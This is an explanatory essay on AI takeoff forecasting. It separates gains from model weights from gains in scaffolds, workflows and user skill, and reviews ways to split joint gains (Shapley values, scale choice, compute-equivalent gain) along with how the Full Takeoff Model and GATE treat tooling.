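# Separating model progress from ecosystem progress in AI takeoff forecasts

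## What counts as the model and what counts as the ecosystem

AI systems become more useful when companies train new models and when people build better software, habits and skills around existing ones. Most records of progress combine the two, since a model does nothing on its own. Forecasts of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating some research and work to far exceeding human ability, often extend such a combined record into the future. That is harmless if both parts keep growing as before, but if they need different inputs and grow at different rates, the forecast depends on how much each contributed to past gains.

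The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set by training. A computer uses them to turn an input text into probabilities for the text that follows. The ecosystem is everything outside the weights that affects the result. Everyday speech doesn't make this distinction. Someone who says "the model" fixed a bug usually means a product with a language model inside it.

### From request to accepted result

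*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces a small request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user types one sentence asking for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Codex puts a good deal of text in front of that sentence before the model receives it: general instructions, which OpenAI writes separately for particular models; a list of tools, including a command line, a planning tool and web search; a note on which folders the agent may write to; any standing instructions the user has saved; and the current directory.

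The model's weights are not used until this point. The model outputs some reasoning and a request to run a command that prints the README. It cannot run the command itself, so Codex runs it, appends the printed text to the conversation and queries the model again. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times. The conversation grows with each pass, and a model can read only a limited amount at once, so Codex replaces the conversation with a condensed version when it exceeds a set length. The loop stops when the model outputs an ordinary message instead of a tool request. In Bolin's example, the user replies that the diagram lacks the bike shed, and a second turn begins.

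The software that assembled the text, ran the command and condensed the conversation is the scaffold. Many engineers call it a harness, and some use the two words for different layers of it. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) acknowledges that no definition is generally accepted. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, uses the words interchangeably for every fixed part of an agent other than the weights.

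*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, gives a formal version. A scaffold *h* consists of three procedures. *C_h* selects what the model sees, *U_h* carries out the model's output and updates the task state, and *T_h* determines when to stop. At each step, the scaffold builds a context *c_t* from the current state, the model *m* draws a response from its distribution π_*m*(· | *c_t*), and *U_h* produces the next state. An agent is the pair (*m*, *h*), and the grader gives the whole run a score between 0 and 1. The weights affect the run only through π_*m*, although *U_h* may also call the model for side tasks such as summarising.

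User skill is what people contribute by choosing tasks, describing them and judging the results. It matters more in practice than tests suggest. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an internal benchmark that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built from its own engineers' sessions. The median task description in that benchmark is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks the report examined. Public benchmark tasks already include much of the explanation that a working programmer may or may not provide.

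The workflow is the sequence of steps, checks and handovers that people arrange around the scaffold, including who tests the diagram or the patch, who reviews it, and what the reviewer can see. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a bug in the company's coding agent that slipped past human reviewers, automated review and several kinds of test. When engineers later reran the automated review with the additional code repositories it needed for context, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. Supplying the repositories changed the workflow, but both models had the same files, so the difference between their results came from the weights. The boundary between scaffold and workflow is often debatable, but both belong to the ecosystem, so this doesn't affect the division between model and ecosystem.

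### A rule for the hard cases

A change belongs to the model if it alters the weights, and to the ecosystem otherwise. Pretraining on a large body of text alters the weights. So do fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to how well the model's attempts score. This holds however small the adjustment is and whichever company makes it.

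Inference compute, the computation spent on running a model rather than training it, counts as part of the ecosystem. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium, so that the models would think for less time before answering. Users complained that the product had become less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on April 7. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the weights were unaffected throughout. However, a model's ability to benefit from long reasoning comes largely from training, so that ability counts as part of the model, while the length of the reasoning counts as part of the ecosystem.

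Stored memory and skill files sit outside the model, although they look more like learning. An agent may do better work because it keeps notes on last week's mistakes or loads a prepared package of instructions for investigating bugs. The scaffold copies these notes and instructions into the context when they seem relevant, so deleting the files removes the improvement.

The same function can belong to either the model or the ecosystem. Codex at first condensed long conversations by prompting the model for a summary, which is scaffold work. Cursor trained Composer 2 to summarise, using reinforcement learning that applied a task's final reward to the summaries written along the way. This favoured summaries that preserved the important information. Cursor found that this consistently reduced errors compared with prompted summaries and used far fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes).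 Under the rule, such a gain counts as model progress, even though a cruder version of the function started in the ecosystem.

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra drew the line elsewhere in "Scale, schlep, and systems", a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She separated scale, meaning larger and more efficient training runs, from "schlep", the unglamorous work of turning a model into something usable. She compared language models to engines, and the systems built on them to cars and jet planes. Her example was ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months even though anyone with an OpenAI account had already been able to use much the same technology. The difference was mostly presentation and marketing. Cotra thought scale had been by far the larger factor up to then, but she would not have been surprised if schlep alone made systems built on GPT-4-class models much more useful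 within five years.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used three categories in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024): computing power, algorithmic efficiency, and "unhobbling", by which he meant removing the obvious handicaps that keep a model from applying what it has learned. Both authors put fine-tuning in the same category as tools and prompts. (In the table, RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, and chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to reason step by step.)

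| Change | Under the rule | Cotra | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training compute | Model | Scale | Compute |
| More efficient training methods | Model | Scale | Algorithmic efficiency |
| Fine-tuning, RLHF | Model | Schlep | Unhobbling |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Ecosystem | Schlep | Unhobbling |
| Tools and scaffolds | Ecosystem | Schlep | Unhobbling |

The third row affects how to read the results that Aschenbrenner cites from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On a set of agent tasks, the base version of GPT-4 scored 5%, the version that OpenAI released after further training scored 20%, and better training, tools and scaffolding raised the score to nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner counts the whole rise as unhobbling. Under the rule, the rise from 5% to 20% is a model gain, and the rise from 20% to nearly 40% mixes model and ecosystem gains that the published figures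 do not separate.

Fine-tuning is cheap compared with pretraining, so someone interested in cost might reasonably group it with prompts, as he does. The argument for drawing the line at the weights is that an experimenter can hold them fixed.

### Models trained inside their scaffolds

The boundary between model and ecosystem is blurred because AI companies now adapt each to the other. Gabriel Chua of OpenAI wrote that Codex models learn "in the presence of the harness", and that the company in turn shapes this scaffold around how the models plan and recover from failure (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cursor trained Composer 2 in the scaffold that the finished product uses. It also adjusts its instructions and tools for each model it adopts from other companies, reasoning that models may favour patterns like those in their training.

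Some of the gain from such training may therefore be knowledge of one particular scaffold. *CoTrace* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers improved a model and its scaffold together. Two trained versions solved 10 and 12 more tasks than the base model on the benchmark used during development. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a different set of 89 command-line tasks, and with the original scaffold, the version trained on worked examples averaged 18.3 tasks and the base model 18.7. The version trained by reinforcement learning solved about one task more than the base model. Both differences were within the noise. Because the tasks and the scaffold changed at once, it is unclear which change removed the trained versions' advantage. On another coding benchmark, the reinforcement-trained version led under both scaffolds tried, so some of its gain did carry over.

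*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) expresses an agent's performance as a ceiling minus a mismatch. The ceiling is the best result the scaffold allows, whatever the model's weights, and the mismatch is how far the model falls short of it. In one experiment, a new scaffold that let the model click several things at once raised the ceiling slightly but raised the mismatch about ten times as much, so performance fell. After further training, the model did better with the new scaffold than the original model had done with the old one. Developers who tested the new scaffold only with frozen weights would have rejected an improvement.

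It is unclear how far this problem extends. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training a model across many small scaffolds to keep it from depending on any one of them. METR (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex, which their makers optimise for their own models, with two general-purpose scaffolds. It found no significant advantage for either product, at least with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on its tasks. The rule identifies where somebody made a change, but forecasters need case-by-case tests to know whether the gain persists in a different scaffold.

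### Units of progress

The simplest measure is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of tasks that an agent completes. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of reported problems in popular Python projects, and a solution counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that scores on it rose from 40% to over 80% in one year, and also that testing an agent tests the scaffold and model together. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that nobody can credit such a score to the weights alone when a redesigned interface changes what the same class of model achieves.

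Effective compute is meant to describe only the model. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so a method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute counts as a tenfold increase. Aschenbrenner estimated that each factor was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, which means effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. Analysts sometimes express ecosystem gains in the same terms, as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the multiple of training compute that would have produced an equal improvement.

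Time horizon expresses ability as a length of human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure: the organisation times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes. If *t* is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

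where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks lengthen, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, since *p* equals one half when *t* equals *h*. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. That is a statement about the difficulty of the tasks; the agent itself usually finishes faster. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than its regular staff, and METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The measurement always involves a scaffold, which METR selects for each model in preliminary trials.

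The research organisation Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method, which Epoch AI borrowed from educational testing, jointly estimates a capability *C_m* for each model and a difficulty *D_b* for each benchmark, such that a model's expected score rises with *C_m* − *D_b*. This makes models that took different tests comparable. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and "GPT-5 (medium)" 150. "Medium" is a reasoning setting, so ECI scores partly reflect inference compute. Epoch AI finds that since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without such reasoning. Reasoning models combine new training with longer thinking, so the faster pace includes both model and ecosystem progress.

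Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or team's work, and it reflects the combined effect of weights, scaffold, workflow and skill. It can be less than one. METR (2026) reports that in a trial in early 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 20% longer to do their work, an uplift of roughly 0.83. A second trial, which began that August, gave no reliable figure, largely because more and more developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI.

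### Why a forecaster needs the split

New weights require training runs, and larger runs require proportionally more money and hardware. Aschenbrenner expected that training with a hundred times GPT-4's compute would require a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. The research behind new weights can also take a long time. OpenAI attributed a rapid series of improvements in Codex to projects spanning months or years. Small updates can be much quicker. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor uses users' reactions to train new weights as often as every five hours. But these updates refined an existing model, and the reported gains were modest, with 2.28% more of the agent's edits surviving in users' code.

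A scaffold change reaches everyone who installs the update. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's instructions that limited the length of the model's messages, then removed it on April 20 after one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. Improvements can spread just as fast, including to models already in use.

Skill and organisation change more slowly, plausibly over months or years. Anthropic says that even switching to a better model takes weeks of testing for teams without their own evaluations, and days for teams with them. Redesigning work around the new model takes longer. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that companies would still be adapting to one generation of AI when a far more capable one arrived, in which case the economic gains might come in a jump.

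The same past trend can therefore lead to quite different futures. METR (2026) found that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or grown nearly sevenfold a year. Suppose, for illustration, that better weights produced two thirds of those doublings, better scaffolds produced the rest, and the two contributions multiply. If training stopped and scaffolds kept improving at the same pace, horizons would grow by a factor of only 1.9 a year. If the shares were reversed, the factor would be 3.6. METR mostly measures with two fairly simple scaffolds, so its trend probably contains less ecosystem progress than either example does. A trend in uplift or revenue would contain much more.

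## How to divide a joint gain between two causes

Anyone who credits two thirds of past progress to better weights needs a way to measure that share. In an invented example, last year's model in last year's scaffold completes 20% of the tasks in a benchmark, and this year's model in this year's scaffold completes 75%. The gain is 55 percentage points, but these two scores aren't enough to tell how much of it came from the model and how much from the scaffold. To learn more, an experimenter has to test the new model in the old scaffold and the old model in the new scaffold.

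| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 30% |
| New model | 50% | 75% |

If the developers install the new model first, the score rises from 20% to 50%, and the new scaffold then takes it to 75%. The model gets credit for 30 points and the scaffold for 25. If they install the scaffold first, the score goes to 30% and then to 75%, so the scaffold gets 10 points and the model 45. The model's share of the gain is therefore 55% if it comes first and 82% if it comes second, even though everyone agrees on the measurements.

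The order matters because the new scaffold is worth 10 points to the old model and 25 to the new one. The difference of 15 points is the interaction. Let *f* be the score, with a first subscript for the model and a second for the scaffold, 0 meaning old and 1 meaning new. Then

interaction = *f*₁₁ − *f*₁₀ − *f*₀₁ + *f*₀₀ = 75 − 50 − 30 + 20 = 15.

The gain consists of 30 points from the model alone, 10 from the scaffold alone and 15 from combining them. If the two are added one at a time, whichever is added last is credited with the 15 points as well as its own. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) makes the same point about agent leaderboards, where a higher score may reflect a better model, a better scaffold or a better match between the two.

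Biewen (2012), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, argues for reporting the interaction separately. If a result requires the joint effort of two people, he writes, it makes no sense to ask what percentage each contributed. He compares this to a change in total sales value when both price and quantity rise. Part of the increase is the extra price on the extra units, and that part would not exist if either price or quantity had stayed the same.

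Interactions can also be negative. Biewen examined the rise in German income inequality between 1999/2000 and 2005/2006. Changes in what the labour market paid for people's characteristics explained about 35% of the rise when he introduced them alone, and tax changes alone explained about 25%, but the two together explained only 48%. The labour market changes had moved more people into the bottom of the distribution, where they paid no income tax, so the tax changes affected fewer people. An agent would plausibly show the same pattern when its model and scaffold supply the same thing. For example, a scaffold that prompts for summaries helps less when the model has already learned to summarise in training.

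### Averaging the two orders

The usual way to get a single pair of numbers is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's gain among its members. It averages each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. With two parts there are two orders, so the model receives (30 + 45)/2 = 37.5 points and the scaffold (10 + 25)/2 = 17.5. Each part gets the gain it produces alone plus half the interaction. The shares always add up to the total, and two analysts with the same four scores will get the same answer. But splitting the interaction equally is a convention, and no measurement supports it over a different split.

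Researchers have already used this method to divide AI progress between other causes. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) attributed roughly 30% to 55% of the improvement in image classifiers to greater computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) credited larger models and datasets with 60% to 95% of the gains in predicting text, and better algorithms with the rest. The algorithms' share depended heavily on the period. It was about 41% between a 2012 network and a 2016 one, but only about 7% between an early transformer in 2018 and GPT-3. All of these causes act through the weights, so both papers divide the model effect and leave out the ecosystem.

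A Shapley share is also a poor guide to what happens if one input stops. If nobody had trained the new model, the score would have risen to 30%, a gain of 10 points rather than the scaffold's Shapley share of 17.5. If nobody had built the new scaffold, the score would have reached 50%. To estimate the effect of a halt in training, a forecaster should use the gain from changing only the scaffold, measured with the last model trained before the halt. If the halt came after the new model, that gain would be 25 points.

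### Why the scale matters

Percentage points treat a rise from 50% to 60% as equal to a rise from 89% to 99%, although the second removes ten of every eleven remaining failures. Statisticians often convert success rates to logits instead, using

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The four scores become −1.39 (both old), 0 (new model only), −0.85 (new scaffold only) and 1.10 (both new), a total gain of 2.48. The model contributes 1.39 if it comes first and 1.95 if it comes last. The interaction is 0.56, and the Shapley values are 1.67 for the model and 0.82 for the scaffold.

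Logits suit capability measures such as METR's time horizon. METR's curve rearranges to logit(*p*) = β ln(*h*/*t*), where *h* is the horizon and *t* is the length of the task, so adding to the logit is the same as multiplying the horizon. If every task in the example took people equally long and β were 1, the new model alone would multiply the horizon by 4 and the new scaffold alone by about 1.7. Together they would multiply it by 12, compared with 6.9 if the two factors were independent.

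The same table has no interaction if the analyst works with ratios. The new model multiplies the old success rate by 2.5, the new scaffold multiplies it by 1.5, and both together multiply it by 3.75, which is exactly 2.5 × 1.5. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the model's share is then 69% whichever change is made first. The result is very different if the analyst uses failure rates from the same four runs. The new model alone cuts the failure rate from 80% to 50%, and the new scaffold alone cuts it to 70%. If the two reductions multiplied, the failure rate with both would be about 44%, but it is actually 25%.

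| Scale | Model's share if first | Model's share if last | Shapley share | Interaction as share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 55% | 82% | 68% | 27% |
| Logits | 56% | 78% | 67% | 23% |
| Logarithm of success rate | 69% | 69% | 69% | 0% |
| Logarithm of failure rate | 40% | 89% | 64% | 48% |

The same problem arises in medical trials that test two treatments at once. In *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, Walter and Belo (2023) define interaction separately for differences, ratios and odds ratios (the logit scale), and warn that if two treatments don't interact on one scale, they do on another. A claim that models and scaffolds "interact strongly" therefore means little without a stated scale. In this example the Shapley share is fairly stable across scales, and *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* also found similar shares when it repeated its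 analysis in log odds. The share that depends on order is much less stable.

Some interactions remain under any rescaling that keeps scores in the same order. Suppose the old model had fallen from 20% to 15% in the new scaffold, while the new model still rose from 50% to 75%. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics paper, explains that no such rescaling can remove this kind of pattern, because it can't turn a loss into a gain or a gain into a loss.

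When two factors multiply, forecasting is simpler because their logarithmic growth rates add, and either factor can stop growing without changing the other's rate. Absolute gains still depend on both. In the example, the 15 extra points are the original 20% multiplied by the model's proportional gain (1.5) and the scaffold's (0.5). However, success rates cannot exceed 100%, and a second upgrade of the same proportions would imply a rate of 281%. Time horizons and revenue have no such ceiling, so a multiplicative model is easier to defend for them.

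### Differences today and growth over time

Many studies of agents, such as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), compare systems available at about the same time and estimate how much of the variance in their scores comes from models and how much from scaffolds. A cause's share of that variance can be large even when its share of growth over time is zero, and vice versa.

Suppose three models scored 20%, 30% and 40% last year, whichever scaffold they ran in. Over the following year, every scaffold adopts the same improvement, worth 20 points, and each model gains 10 points from new weights. The models now score 50%, 60% and 70%, still regardless of scaffold. Models explain all of the variance in this year's results and scaffolds explain none, even though scaffolds produced 20 of the 30 points of growth. This scenario is realistic because useful scaffold techniques are easy to copy. Conversely,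 if every year's leaderboard includes the same crude scaffold and the same refined one, scaffolds will explain a good deal of the variance without contributing to growth.

Epidemiologists faced this problem decades ago. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) distinguishes the causes of individual cases from the causes of a population's rate of disease. Rose argued that if everyone in a population is equally exposed to a harmful agent, comparing its sick and healthy members can show who is susceptible to the agent but cannot identify the agent as a cause. *Economic and social determinants of disease*, Marmot's 2001 commentary on Rose's paper, applies this to smoking. If everyone in a population had smoked equally, smoking would explain none of the differences in who developed lung cancer.

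Marmot also gave figures from a study of British civil servants. Age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the variance between individuals in deaths from lung cancer, because most smokers do not die of it. Yet smokers accounted for 95% of those deaths. Similarly, scaffolds or models could explain a small share of the variance and still play a large role in the trend.

### A table of vintages

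To measure shares of growth, researchers would have to combine models from several years with ecosystems from several years. The table below uses invented scores to extend the earlier example to three vintages, with the four original scores in the corners.

| | 2024 ecosystem | 2025 ecosystem | 2026 ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | **20%** | 25% | 30% |
| 2025 model | 32% | **40%** | 48% |
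| 2026 model | 50% | 62.5% | **75%** |

Each row shows the effect of a changing ecosystem on fixed weights, and each column shows the effect of new weights in a fixed ecosystem. Ordinary records of progress contain only the scores on the diagonal, shown in bold, because people mostly use each year's models with that year's tools. Those scores don't determine how to divide the gain, since many different sets of off-diagonal scores would fit them equally well. *CurveShift* (2026) warns that on benchmarks of long agent tasks, models and scaffolds develop together, which confounds any comparison between eras. It avoided the problem by studying contest programming, where the models worked without an agent scaffold.

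More vintages also make the order of counting less important. From 2024 to 2025, the model accounts for 12 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes last. From 2025 to 2026, the figures are 22.5 and 27. Over both years, its contribution lies between 34.5 and 42 points, a narrower range than the 30 to 45 from a single two-year step. The yearly Shapley values add up to 38.25 points for the model and 16.75 for the ecosystem. The range narrows because interaction shrinks faster than the separate effects as the steps get smaller, as Biewen explains. The yearly calculation also needs only the cells next to the diagonal, so researchers could skip the hardest runs, which pair a model with a scaffold two years older or newer.

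Parts of such a table already exist. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found three submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard that paired Claude 3.5 Sonnet with versions of one scaffold, epam-ai-run. They solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks, a rise from about 40% to 63%. These results look like part of a row, but Anthropic used the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet for two releases. If the submissions used both, some of the rise could come from new weights. The results also come from a single developer, whose early version may have been unusually weak.

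The rest of the table is hard to fill in. Companies withdraw old models, and an old scaffold may require output in a format that a new model doesn't produce. Researchers can repair the scaffold so that the test runs, but the scaffold is then partly new. Human skill is the hardest to restore, because nobody can return a programmer to what she knew in 2024. Researchers can replay saved prompts on a different model, as some have done with image generators, but a saved prompt preserves only a small part of what its writer knew. A realistic vintage table would therefore cover scaffolds much better than workflow and organisation.

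### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out four steps for calculating a compute-equivalent gain:

1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the technique under study.
2. Measure the performance *p** of a model trained with the same compute *C*, with the technique.
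3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model without the technique would need to reach *p**.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C* to get the compute-equivalent gain.

On a graph of capability against training compute, the gain from a technique is the horizontal distance between the curves with and without it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the same picture for better training software, which lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute or a higher capability with the same compute.

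Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and ran no experiments. They looked for cases in which a small model with a technique beat a larger model without it, and used the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the technique's gain. For few-shot prompting, which means putting solved examples in the prompt, they used results from GPT-3. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, a version with 6.7 billion parameters did better with examples than the version with 175 billion did without them. Both had trained on the same amount of text, so compute was proportional to size and the gain was above 26. On two other benchmarks, the gain was only about 2.

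Their main estimate for an agent scaffold is for LATS, which explores a tree of possible actions, tests the code it writes and reflects on its failures. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 with a simple few-shot prompt. OpenAI had not published either model's training compute, but common estimates put GPT-4's at about ten times GPT-3.5's.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference cost, relative to the plain model | Alters weights? |
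|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Above 26 on SuperGLUE, about 2 on two others | 5 to 50 times | No |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Above 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times | No |
| LATS agent | Above 10 on HumanEval | About 80 times | No |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a verifier | Above 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times | Trains a second model |
| Toolformer, a model trained to use tools | Above 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | No increase | Yes |

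The estimates describe how much these techniques helped models released between 2020 and 2023. Developers have since trained reasoning models to work step by step without a special prompt, so chain-of-thought prompting presumably adds much less now. Like Aschenbrenner's "unhobbling", the paper's category of "post-training enhancements" includes some changes to the weights, such as Toolformer's.

The gain doesn't account for the computation needed to run the system. LATS matched the effect of a tenfold increase in training compute on HumanEval by using about 80 times more computation per problem: up to eight levels of search, with five candidates at each level and two model calls per candidate. That may be worthwhile for someone who needs one difficult answer and cannot afford to train a model, but a company answering millions of requests might prefer to train a larger model.

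Several of the estimates are also fragile. The figure for chain-of-thought prompting came from PaLM, a Google model family whose largest member had too little training data for its size. This made extra compute look less useful than it was, which inflated the gain. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with data from another family, seven of eight benchmarks gave gains between 1.2 and 2. The eighth gave a meaningless result because the larger model scored worse than the smaller one. Researchers may also have chosen benchmarks on which their techniques did especially well. And if the plain model cannot do a task at all, such as running code or browsing the web, no amount of training compute would match the scaffold, so the ratio has no meaning.

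Here too, the model and scaffold interact, so any single figure for a scaffold's gain depends on the scale of the model used to measure it. Suppose that the new model in the original two-by-two table differs from the old one only in having ten times the training compute, and that logits rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The new scaffold's gain is then about 2.4 when measured on the old model and about 6.2 when measured on the new one.

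Experiments on training methods confirm that this can matter a lot. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models and measured the gains from individual improvements since the LSTM, an older type of network. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total gain by a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together gave only 7.9. Davidson and colleagues had suspected diminishing returns of this kind among post-training techniques but lacked the data to check.

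The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, by contrast, widened as compute increased. Gundlach and colleagues therefore estimate that a series of transformers of one modern design, each trained with more compute than the last, would appear to gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to the LSTM. Relative to an ordinary transformer, the same series would have a constant twofold advantage. Their experiments used models of up to 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models are extrapolations. They did not test scaffolds but note that scaffolding gains could depend on scale in the same way.

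Researchers still use the unit for newer systems. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* put the gain from early reasoning models at around 10 on three science and mathematics benchmarks, which again mixes model and ecosystem gains. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems plan and interpret machine-learning experiments, uses a related measure of how efficiently a system turns compute into research results. A scaffold that made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer raised its efficiency by a factor of 1.38, or 1.4 months of progress at the recent pace. The 95% confidence interval for that factor ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the scaffold may have made no difference to efficiency. It also increased total cost by 53%.

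## How takeoff models treat tooling and human skill

A compute-equivalent gain expresses the benefit of a better scaffold as an amount of extra training compute. The main quantitative takeoff models treat AI progress as a whole in much the same way. They estimate how fast effective compute will grow and how much of it AI needs to do a given share of human work, then combine the two estimates to predict when AI will reach that share. Scaffolds, workflows and human skill seldom have their own variables. Their effects are either left out or included in some other quantity, and the choice of quantity determines what a takeoff model predicts when AI models and their ecosystem stop improving at the same rate.

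### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His Full Takeoff Model tracks the largest training run in the world, using the identity

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

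A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and "software" is the quality of the algorithms for training AI.

Software improves with research. Davidson fitted historical data and found that each doubling of cumulative research effort had produced about 1.25 doublings of software, so that

software ∝ (cumulative research effort)^1.25.

If cumulative effort grows by 25% a year, software grows by about 31% and doubles every 2.2 years. AI can supply some of that effort. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes three production functions, one each for ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute, and AI gradually takes over tasks in all three. In software research, the computers that run experiments serve as the capital, so a shortage of them can hold back progress however much AI labour is available.

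The automation schedule links the size of the training run to the share of tasks AI can perform. In Davidson's best guess, AI can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks after 10^32 FLOP of training and all of them after 10^36, assuming 2020 algorithms. Crossing that ten-thousandfold gap would take about 12 years with human investment alone. AI's contribution to research and the economy cuts this to about five years, and when Davidson sampled thousands of combinations of uncertain inputs, the median was about three years. These are 2023 estimates, and compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected.

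Davidson's model accounts for the ecosystem in its definition of "readily". AI can readily perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the necessary engineering and rearrange their workflows, and if they could finish within a year by making it a priority. Each threshold therefore includes up to a year of building scaffolds, redesigning jobs and training staff. But the thresholds don't change when tooling improves. If scaffolds improved enough for a model trained with 10^31 FLOP to do 20% of the work, the equations would not reflect it, and a user would have to lower the threshold by hand.

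The one-year limit also means that an ecosystem that adapts slowly makes takeoff faster by Davidson's measure, because it delays the start more than the end. Handing part of a job to a machine usually means reorganising the rest of it. If companies have only a year to do that, a model may need to be nearly good enough to take over all of the work before it can take over a fifth of it. This narrows the gap between the two thresholds.

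Davidson's model represents one ecosystem input separately, the time an AI is given to think. More thinking time can make up for a smaller training run, and he guessed that it could reduce the run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Including this trade-off brought his best-guess date forward by about five years.

The model contains no delay between developing an AI and using it, so changes in workflow and skill affected Davidson's conclusions mainly through judgements he made outside the simulation. In his personal forecast, he lengthened takeoff by about 30% to account for slow deployment, slow reassignment of staff and unmodelled tasks such as gathering data. He expected shorter delays inside AI research than in the wider economy, because research tools face fewer regulations and no distrustful customers. For the economy as a whole, he guessed elsewhere that AI would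 take about ten years to go from being deployed in 20% of tasks to more than 95%, provided it was aligned with human intentions.

### GATE

Epoch AI built a successor with a fuller economy. In *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), an imaginary planner decides each year how much of the world's output to consume and how much to invest in chips, other capital, hardware research and software research. Software efficiency *S* is the number of effective operations that one real operation is worth. It starts at 1 and grows at the rate

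(*dS*/*dt*) / *S* = θ × *S*^(−φ) × *I*^λ × Λ(*S*),

where *I* is annual spending on software research. The default for λ is 0.14, so spending ten times as much raises the growth rate by only 38%. The default for φ is 0.32, which means that every doubling of *S* lowers the growth rate by about a fifth as good ideas become harder to find. The constant θ makes the initial spending of $5 billion a year produce 70% annual growth. The last factor, Λ, falls from 1 towards 0 as software approaches a ceiling, by default 10,000 times its starting level.

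The world's stock of effective compute, *C*, then follows

*dC*/*dt* = *C* × (growth rate of *S*) − δ*C* + (new hardware) × *S*,

where δ is the 30% of chips that wear out or become obsolete each year. According to the first term, a better algorithm upgrades every existing chip at once, whereas a better chip design helps only the chips that the planner buys afterwards. The planner divides the stock between training and running AI. Whatever goes to training adds to the largest training run, which grows continuously, with no separate generations of models.

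In the automation schedule, the share of tasks AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective FLOP, from 10% at the start to 100% at 10^36.5. With the default settings, the rise begins at about 10^30.5, so each tenfold increase in effective FLOP adds about 15 percentage points.

If better scaffolds had a compute-equivalent gain of ten, AI could do another 15% of all tasks with the same weights. GATE omits this effect because its automation schedule depends only on training compute and a multiplier for extra thinking. By default, the multiplier is the square root of the extra running compute, which can reach 100,000 times the minimum, so longer thinking can have the same effect as a training run about 300 times larger. That is a large ecosystem effect under the rule used here, but because it is capped, it can't keep raising the level of automation year after year.

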